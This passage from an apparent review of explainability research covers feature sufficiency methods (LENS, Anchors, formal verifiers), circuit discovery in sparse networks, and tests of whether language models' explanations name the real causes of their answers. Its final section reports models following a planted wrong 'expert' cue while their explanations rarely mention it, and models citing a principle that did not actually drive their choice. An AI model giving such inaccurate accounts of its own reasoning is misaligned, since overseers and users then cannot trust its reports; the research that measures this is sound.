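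Watson and colleagues define necessity this way because they consider a factor necessary to the extent that it covers every path to the outcome. Their measure helps someone who wants to know whether people without guarantors get loans. But it doesn't show whether a feature made a difference to one applicant, and calling it "necessity" could lead readers to think it does. LENS can reproduce Pearl's measure by treating the *lack* of a guarantor as the factor and calculating how sufficient it is for a refusal.

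### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

*Anchors* (2018), another popular method, fits the same scheme. It looks for a set of conditions with a precision above some threshold, where precision is the same as sufficiency in LENS. Among those sets, it tries to find the one that applies to the most inputs. For Maya, it would return "has a guarantor", which applies to half of all applicants, instead of "high income and low debt", which applies to a quarter. The answer is correct, but it leaves out the second route.

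A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Suppose Omar has a high income but also high debt and no guarantor, and the model refuses him a loan. He could get the loan by reducing his debt or finding a guarantor, and a counterfactual explanation names the easier option. In LENS, this means searching for the most easily achieved factor that is sufficient for the opposite outcome. The user has to specify how hard each change is, since a guarantor may be easy for one person to find and impossible for another.

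### How well LENS performed

Watson and colleagues first compared LENS with SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, on loan applications from the public German Credit dataset and emails from a spam collection. They selected between one and nine features for each decision, and LENS's features were more sufficient than SHAP's top-ranked ones whatever the number of features. We would expect this, since LENS searches for sufficient sets and SHAP doesn't, but it shows that the features with the highest scores may not together be sufficient for the decision.

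On 100 loan applications with a threshold of 0.9, Anchors gave explanations that fell short of the threshold for 14% of the applications, while all of LENS's explanations met it. On census records, LENS found smaller changes than DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, for the vast majority of 50 people.

A network trained on film reviews wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for that classification, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made it negative. The network correctly classified "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors gave six of the phrase's seven words as the explanation, but LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was sufficient on its own.

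The main obstacle is that each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, and twenty features already have about a million. LENS can't be applied directly to an image with hundreds of pixels, so someone has to group the inputs into larger units first. For the spam experiment, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line.

### Explanations with proofs

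LENS and Anchors estimate sufficiency from samples, so they can miss a rare input that would change the decision. Other methods use a *verifier*, a program that can prove that no input within a given range leads to a different decision. The basic method starts with all features fixed at their actual values. It then lets one feature take any allowed value and runs the verifier. If the verifier proves that the decision stays the same, the feature stays free; otherwise, the method fixes it again. The method repeats this step for each remaining feature.

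If we release Maya's guarantor first, her income and debt still guarantee approval, so the guarantor can stay released. Releasing her income or her debt as well would allow a refusal, so we have to keep both, and the explanation is "high income and low debt". If we start with income and debt instead, we can release both but have to keep the guarantor, which is then the explanation.

Both answers are *subset-minimal*, meaning we can't remove any feature from them without losing the guarantee. Only the guarantor is also the *smallest* sufficient set, the one with the fewest features. If the verifier can answer every query, the method always finds a subset-minimal set, using only one query per feature. But it may not find the smallest set, because its answer depends on the order in which it tries the features.

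Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a 2020 proof that it is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For neural networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is probably harder still. A set qualifies only if every way of filling in the other features gives the same decision, and for a neural network, even checking this for one proposed set is hard.

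If we accept some exceptions to make the task easier, for example by requiring the decision to hold with a probability of 0.7, fixing more features can make an explanation worse. The model refuses 75% of applicants without a guarantor, but only 50% of those who also have a high income. Omar has no guarantor and a high income, so adding his income to "he has no guarantor" lowers the probability of refusal from 0.75 to 0.5, below the required 0.7.

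This can mislead the removal method. If we release Omar's debt first, the chance of refusal falls to 0.5, so we keep the debt. The same happens with the guarantor. We can then release his income, which leaves "no guarantor and high debt", although "no guarantor" alone would have met the threshold. A second pass would correct this mistake, but in other cases no number of passes would. Bassan and colleagues show that the problem disappears if we average over all inputs and ask which features determine the model's decisions in general, rather than why it refused Omar.

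### Faster proofs in 2025 and 2026

To make each query faster, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike, and track the error this could introduce. If the small network's decision is guaranteed despite that error, so is the original's. If not, the program looks for an input that changes the small network's decision and tries it on the original. If the original's decision changes too, the feature being tested has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the program makes the small network slightly larger and tries again.

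On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the new method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds. On photographs of German traffic signs (GTSRB), it cut the time from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours. With a 100-second limit on MNIST, the new method reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, and the old one to 409.

They also checked the explanations that Anchors gave for the same kinds of images. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets guaranteed the decision for only 25% of the MNIST images and 17% of the traffic signs. A set that holds up in random samples may therefore have exceptions that a verifier can find. Anchors aims for a high probability rather than a guarantee, so these figures don't mean it failed at its own task.

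It would be faster to release many features at once, but we can't do this by testing them individually. We could release any one of Maya's three conditions, but releasing all three would allow a refusal. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this by calculating a limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another answer. They can safely release a group of pixels if the limits add up to less than the network's margin in favour of its decision. They then recalculate the limits, which are now tighter, and look for more pixels to release. This table compares the results with those of VeriX+, the leading earlier method:

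| Network | VeriX+ pixels | VeriX+ seconds | FAME pixels | FAME seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three of them. Its explanations may still contain pixels that a more exact verifier could show to be unnecessary, whereas VeriX+'s are subset-minimal. FAME's can still be smaller because the two methods may arrive at different sets, just as "guarantor" is a smaller set than "high income and low debt". Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies small photographs, which they believe no one had done before with formal guarantees.

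Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, found a way to find the smallest set by restricting the kind of network. They use *neural additive models*, which add up the scores of several small networks that each receive only a few features. Suppose the lender's model starts at −0.5, adds 1 point for a guarantor and 1 point for having both a high income and low debt, and approves any total of 0 or more. Maya scores 1.5. Releasing her guarantor could lower her score by 1 point, and so could releasing her income, her debt or both. She is still approved if she loses up to 1.5 points, so we can release income and debt together but not the guarantor as well. The smallest explanation is therefore the guarantor.

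Their program does the same with more features. A verifier works out how much each group of features could lower the score, and another program finds the fewest features that have to stay fixed. This is efficient if the features form small groups that don't interact. Refaeli and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, the problem is as hard as it is for neural networks in general, even if each part of the model receives only a limited number of features.

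Their method gave smaller explanations on average than the removal method on all nine datasets tested. On German Credit, it fixed 31% of the features and took 216 seconds, compared with 66% and 3,064 seconds for the removal method. On HELOC, a home-equity loan dataset, it fixed 21% in 710 seconds, compared with 55% in 2,991 seconds. It was slower than the removal method on California Housing, which has few features.

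None of these methods works on the largest AI systems, because verifiers can't handle networks of that size. Refaeli and colleagues suggest training an additive model to imitate a larger network and explaining the imitation instead. In their experiments, the imitation was about as accurate as the original. But two models can be equally accurate for different reasons, so a proof about the imitation doesn't guarantee anything about the original.

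### Which alternative inputs count?

A feature is sufficient only relative to some range of alternatives, and changing the range can change the explanation. If the lender accepts applications only from people with low debt, high income alone is sufficient. Chockler and Halpern's definition makes every explanation relative to a set of situations that someone has chosen to consider.

The proofs in the main 2025 and 2026 experiments cover only small changes to the input, although Refaeli and colleagues also tested their method on the full range of inputs. In the FAME experiments, each free pixel could change by at most 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. If 122 pixels are sufficient under these limits, changing the others slightly can't make the network classify a 7 as a 1, but erasing them completely still might.

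An explanation can even be empty under this restriction. Suppose the lender counts an income above $50,000 as high, and Maya earns $80,000. If her income can vary by only $10,000, it can't affect the decision. If the same is true of her debt, and the guarantor can't vary, the verifier can guarantee approval without fixing any feature. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed only small changes on a breast cancer dataset, their explanations contained 1.6% of the features on average. If they used the standard version of the dataset, which has 30 features, the average was about half a feature, so at least half of the explanations were empty. An empty explanation shows that none of the allowed changes would alter the decision, but it doesn't show which features the decision was based on.

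Allowing larger changes creates a different problem, because some combinations of values never occur. A program that mixes features from different people may test a model on a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and we may learn little from the result about how the model treats real applicants. We can avoid this by considering only combinations that do occur, but then a feature can seem to matter because it predicts other features that the model uses. If every surgeon who applies has a high income and low debt, "is a surgeon" is sufficient for approval even if the model never receives the applicant's job. Programs that calculate Shapley values differ on this choice, which is one reason they can give different scores for the same decision.

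Text has no obvious neutral value to replace a word with. Watson and colleagues would normally have used a marker for an unknown word, but their film-review network classified that marker as positive, so they replaced words in the positive review with "plate" instead. The finding that "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient therefore depends partly on how the network processes "plate".

### Choosing among many minimal sets

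Maya's approval has only two minimal sufficient sets, but a decision can have far more. Suppose a model approves a loan if most of 21 conditions hold, and an applicant meets all of them. Approval takes at least 11 conditions, so every set of 11 is a minimal sufficient set, and there are 352,716 such sets. A program that returns one of them gives a correct explanation, but nothing about the decision makes that set a better explanation than the others.

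Whoever runs the program can influence the answer by choosing which feature to test first. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have a high income and low debt, and also approves every man. If a man has a high income and low debt, the lender can test his sex first, drop it because the other two features are sufficient, and report that the model approved him for his income and debt. The report would be true and subset-minimal, but it would leave out the discrimination. An auditor can prevent this by asking for all the minimal sets, as LENS provides, or by checking whether the sensitive feature appears in any of them. The auditor could also look at refusals, since a woman refused for high debt would have got the loan if she were a man.

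### Causes of the decision and causes in the world

All of these methods change the model's inputs. Changing a person's circumstances is different because one change can lead to others. Judging by the model's rule, Omar needs to reduce his debt or find a guarantor. A raise to his already high salary would not itself change the model's decision, but he could use the money to pay off his debt and then get the loan.

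Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a 23-year-old man who was refused a loan by a model trained on the German Credit dataset. When they treated his features as independent, the suggested changes included getting a highly skilled job, shortening the loan to 30 months, or being 65 and owning a home. They then used a causal model, made up for the example, in which age affects several other features. The smallest change was now to be 24, because changing his age also changed the features that depended on it. They had set the threshold for sufficiency at 0, so these changes might not have reliably reversed the decision. A mistake in the causal model would also have led to bad advice.

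A feature can also cause an approval without making the applicant more likely to repay. A guarantor protects the lender from a loss but may have no effect on whether Maya keeps up her payments. "She has a guarantor" correctly explains why the model approved her, even if the lender was wrong to use that rule. To find out whether the rule is good, the lender has to study what happens to the loans.

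## Which internal parts of a network are necessary or sufficient for its behaviour?

Two networks can make the same decision on every loan application and still work differently inside, so testing them with different inputs can't tell them apart. To find out how a network works, researchers look for *circuits*, small parts of the network that may produce one behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising parts of the network to see how the output changes.

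### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Suppose the adder's inputs A and B are on, C is off, and we think the first AND gate turned on the carry. To test whether this gate was sufficient, we hold the outputs of the second AND gate and both XOR gates at 0. The OR gate still receives a 1 from the first AND gate, so the carry stays on. To test whether the gate was necessary, we hold its output at 0 and let the other gates work normally. The carry turns off, so the gate passes both tests.

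The first AND gate would fail the tests for both necessity and sufficiency if A and C were on instead, because the carry would then come from the second AND gate. Researchers therefore have to specify which inputs a claim about a circuit covers.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits in five language models. One task was to choose a verb to follow "The keys on the cabinet". They recorded the model's internal activity on "The key on the cabinet", then ran the model on the original phrase, replacing all activity outside the circuit with the recorded values. If the circuit contains all the parts that matter, the model should still choose "are", even though the rest of the model has values from the singular phrase.

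Let m(X) be the model's score when only the parts in X work normally. In this task, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. If M is the whole model, C is the circuit and ∅ means no parts at all, then:

Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

For example, if the whole model scores 0.8, the circuit scores 0.66, and the model with no parts working normally scores −0.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.26 / 1.4 = 0.9. A value below 1 means the circuit lacks some helpful parts, and a value above 1 suggests it lacks parts that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained 0.71% of the connections between a model's components for the verb task and 3% for a task about the colours of objects.

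This is a narrow sense of "faithfulness", because it measures only whether the circuit is sufficient. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, describes two further criteria. Here ∖ means "without":

- **Completeness:** for every set K of parts in the circuit, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model should leave them with similar scores.
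- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of its other parts for which |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large. Each part should make a difference, at least when certain others are missing.

Without minimality, the whole network would count as a perfect circuit for everything it does. Checking these criteria exactly is rarely practical, because a circuit with 30 parts has more than a billion possible sets K.

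### Three ways to neutralise a part

Researchers can set a part's activity to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on another input. These methods can give different results for the same part.

Suppose a neuron always outputs 5, and later parts of the network rely on that constant. Setting it to 0 disrupts the network, so the neuron seems necessary. Replacing its output with its average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing, because both are also 5.

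Suppose a neuron outputs 1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one, and both are equally common. Its average is 0, so setting it to zero or to its average removes the information about which mark came first. Swapping in its value from a text with the other mark supplies false information instead, so the network should output the wrong mark.

Hanna and colleagues prefer swapping because a zero, and sometimes an average, can push a network's activity outside the range it learned to handle. But swapping can miss parts of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to recall whether a variable in a computer program holds text or a set. The two programs in each test pair use the same variable name, so swapping between them leaves the name unchanged and would miss the part of the circuit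 that copies it. Averaging over many programs would disrupt that part and reveal it.

The choice of replacement values can affect a study's conclusions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared the circuits of an image classifier with those of versions that had most of their weights removed. One version, with 90% of its weights removed, had larger circuits than the original when the replacement values were averages, but there was no clear difference when the values came from other images.

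*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared ten methods of ranking a language model's parts by importance. The methods whose circuits had the highest faithfulness tended to be the worst at identifying which parts could be permanently deleted without a loss of accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model and one set of yes-or-no questions.

### Training a network with few connections

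In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes circuits hard to find and read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons to be active at a time.

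The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They trained an on-off switch for every *node* (a neuron, or a channel that carries information between layers), penalising both wrong predictions and the number of nodes kept. They fixed the discarded nodes at their average activity. The target was a loss of 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

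The simplest circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. It relies on an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier in the text. The head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies a "value" mainly from the positions that match best. The circuit works in four steps:

1. The model represents an opening single mark and an opening double mark in separate channels.
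2. One neuron combines these into a signal that is positive for either mark. Another gives a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it finds the opening mark and ignores the text in between. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the current position.
4. The copied value makes the matching closing mark more likely.

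The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

In ablation tests, the model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance dropped severely when they fixed only the circuit's nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore describes the connections in the quotation circuit as both sufficient and necessary.

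Gao and colleagues worked out how only three circuits operate, each in about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. The circuit for closing lists provides the best evidence that such explanations can be right. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If this is how the model works, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

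Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect the method to produce a leading model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this extra computation as a limitation, and also the difficulty of keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

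Removing weights from a finished network takes less computation but doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruning cut the number of weights in circuits by a factor of three to nine, but the circuits made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights and involved slightly more of the network's units.

Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, using maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

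### Readable circuits that may be wrong

Jacob Drori repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match what the complete models were doing.

One test used a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

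Some parts also worked differently inside the circuit. One attention head focused on the person's name in the complete model but gave every word equal weight in the circuit. One node responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names in the circuit.

Drori also used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every sentence in the search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The complete model must have used something like the first rule, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender. In 77 of 100 runs, the search found a circuit that did well on sentences with one man and one woman. Many of those circuits followed only the second rule and failed when both people had the same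 gender.

A reply to Drori suggests how this can happen. Suppose one part of a model pushes the output strongly towards "he" and another pushes equally strongly against it, so that together they have no effect. If a search removes the second part, nothing cancels the first, and the result is a strong signal that the complete model never had. With enough parts to choose from, a search can produce almost any behaviour this way. The reply proposes letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to neutralise, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to defeat even a correct circuit.

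These results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. Drori set discarded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The list-closing circuit also correctly predicted new mistakes by the complete model, which a circuit following the wrong pronoun rule could not do. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

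Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace the values of each supposedly irrelevant node with its values from randomly chosen inputs, and swap values that supposedly mean the same thing. If the circuit is right, the model should perform as well as before.

A circuit can also be complete and still not work. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads for sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to finish with the recipient's name. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the model's neurons and left all 26 heads in place. Heads that normally promote the right name now made it less likely, and the model was right only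 17.7% of the time. The heads are sufficient only if the neurons around them are working properly.

### Two routes to the same output

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems, since many also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

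It recommends applying the same method to random networks for comparison. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1). A trained network that beats all 20 random networks has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Beating random networks doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so the network always outputs X. Either route alone would be enough, like Maya's two routes to her loan.

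To test a proposed circuit, we hold any node outside it at 0. We can also compare what each circuit predicts with what the network does when we set A ourselves:

| Proposed circuit | Y with the other nodes at 0 | Predicted Y if we set A to 0 | Predicted Y if we set A to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | X | X | X |
| A and B | X | X | 1 |
| *Actual network* | X | X | 1 |

All three circuits pass the sufficiency test in the first column of results. A and B tie for smallest, and no general preference for simple explanations can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

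Interventions on a single node distinguish between the three explanations. Setting A to 0 rules out "A alone", because the output still follows X. Setting A to 1 rules out "B alone", because the output is always 1. Only "A and B" correctly predicts the output in both cases.

The necessity test also favours "A and B", since removing either node alone changes nothing. The completeness formula does too, because removing A from the circuit "A alone" leaves nothing to produce the output, while the full network still works without A. "A and B" also passes the minimality formula, because A makes a difference once B is gone. The minimality formula only excludes parts that never matter, and doesn't require the smallest sufficient circuit.

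We can easily choose the right interventions here because we know the wiring. In a large network, a second route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of parts to test. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) suggests that spare routes are common. It divided the activity of two language models into features and found that removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features made any difference in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Someone who tested features only individually could wrongly conclude that the rest do nothing.

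### Describing single weights

A circuit explains one behaviour on one set of inputs, but its parts may have other functions on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead examines when a single weight matters across all of a model's inputs.

Researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then proposed up to 100 short rules describing what those places had in common. Removing one weight changed predictions mostly near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

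To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.008, that recovers 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that always applies would score 100%.

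This table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed, first on the text used to write the rules and then in a stricter test on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The difference between the columns shows how easily a plausible description can fit the examples that inspired it. But the sparse models still did far better than the dense ones on new text. These results don't depend on Gao and colleagues' search for circuits. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description, and a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

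### What else makes an explanation good

Researchers may have to choose between several circuits that all pass the ablation tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look to the philosophy of science for help. In their framework, an explanation of a network is valid only if it meets four conditions: it concerns the network itself, refers to real parts of it, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out to be false. They then list virtues that make a valid explanation more likely to be true, and consider three of them most important:

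- *Simplicity* can mean having few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- *Fruitfulness* is success with data that nobody had when they formed the explanation.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes make it worse. Formally, it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity.

The list-closing circuit does well on the last two. The explanation that the model averages over the text accounts for both its successes and its failures, and it led Gao and colleagues to discover the failures. The explanation that the model counts brackets, except in long lists, would also fit its behaviour, but the exception is arbitrary.

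Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research does well on accuracy and making testable claims, but badly on *unification*, or explaining many behaviours with the same parts. For example, Hanna and colleagues found that of all the connections in the circuits for two tasks, typically only about 11% belong to both circuits. Circuit research also has few general laws, such as rules about which circuits a network will develop.

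They consider a method called *compact proofs* promising because it tests several virtues of an explanation together. It uses the explanation to prove that a network will be right on at least a certain proportion of inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives an exact result but takes a long time. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee, because it covers many inputs at once. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

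Both explanations of the two-route network are equally simple and accurate, so none of these virtues is a reason to choose A over B. The honest conclusion is that either route is enough.

### Who is doing the explaining?

When Gao and colleagues traced the quotation circuit, they did much of what Bieger and Thórisson ask of a system. They picked out the few parts that mattered and described how those parts produced the result. But the explanation came from the researchers; the network only predicts Python code and can't tell anyone why it chose a double mark.

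Conversely, a large dense model may clearly explain how an adder works even though nobody can trace the circuits that produced the explanation.

A circuit can still be evidence of what a system understands. Suppose researchers gave a language model a wiring diagram of an adder and found a circuit inside the model that calculated H, X and Y from the diagram. If the circuit passed the tests in this section, they would have good reason to think the model was using the wiring and not a table of eight results. The quotation circuit is weaker evidence, because it copies the type of mark without representing why Python needs the marks to match. Even a model with a circuit for the adder could fail the explanation test if its answers to questions about adders came from another part of the model.

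## Do AI systems name the real causes of their own decisions?

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model usually replies with a plausible reason. It writes that reason by running a new computation, which starts from the question and its earlier answer. This computation does not necessarily use whatever produced the answer. The model may instead write a sensible reason, as an outsider could.

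An explanation of a decision is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient but not for another whose record differs only in age. Age made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a cause like this and checking whether the model mentions it, or by checking whether the model's explanations help someone predict its other answers.

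### Planting a cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations often omitted the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues in only a minority of cases.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) repeated the test with small open models and 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once with this sentence added: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The expert's answer was always wrong. The table shows how much more often the models chose that answer when they saw the sentence, and how often their explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

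| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's answer (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |

Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when the expert had not determined its answer. It did so in 16.7% of the cases where it resisted the cue, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it followed the cue.

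The explanations stopped after 48 tokens (words or word fragments), and a few broke off just before "expert" or something like it. Longer explanations might have mentioned the cue more often, but probably not often enough to close such a large gap.

This kind of test becomes less useful as models improve, because when a model ignores the cue, its explanation has no influence from the cue to mention. The test also covers only causes that a researcher thought to plant.

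### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation that gives a model's real reasons should help us predict how the model will answer similar questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In *forward simulation*, someone predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation often gives away the answer it explains.

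In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven public datasets. Six asked for predictions about people, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon leave a company. The seventh asked whom a self-driving car should save. For each of 7,000 pairs of questions, five other models were given the first question and the original model's answer, and predicted how it would answer the second. They did this once with the original model's explanation and once without it.

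The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. In most of the datasets, both questions described real records, which avoided invented cases such as medical histories that could never occur.

Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of the explanations as the share of the predictors' errors that they removed:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

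For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Even perfect explanations could not have brought the gain to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, and 34.9% out of a possible 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the gap between these gains and 100%.

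The benefit also depended on the subject, with an average gain across the models of 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving car. In one of the car's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Either model might have answered differently on another attempt, but the principle was probably not the reason for the first decision, because it still applied after the swap.

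Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which both people and models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

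### What an outsider could have guessed

A helpful explanation may still not come from the model's actual reasons, because any sensible account of a diagnosis might help someone predict the next one. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the gains for the three best models in each family:

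| Model family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from models reading their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models had none to read and still did slightly better.

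However, the outsiders' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was something another competent model could guess from the question and the answer. The rest might reflect what a model has learned about its own habits rather than a record of how it made the particular decision.

### Causes found in real conversations

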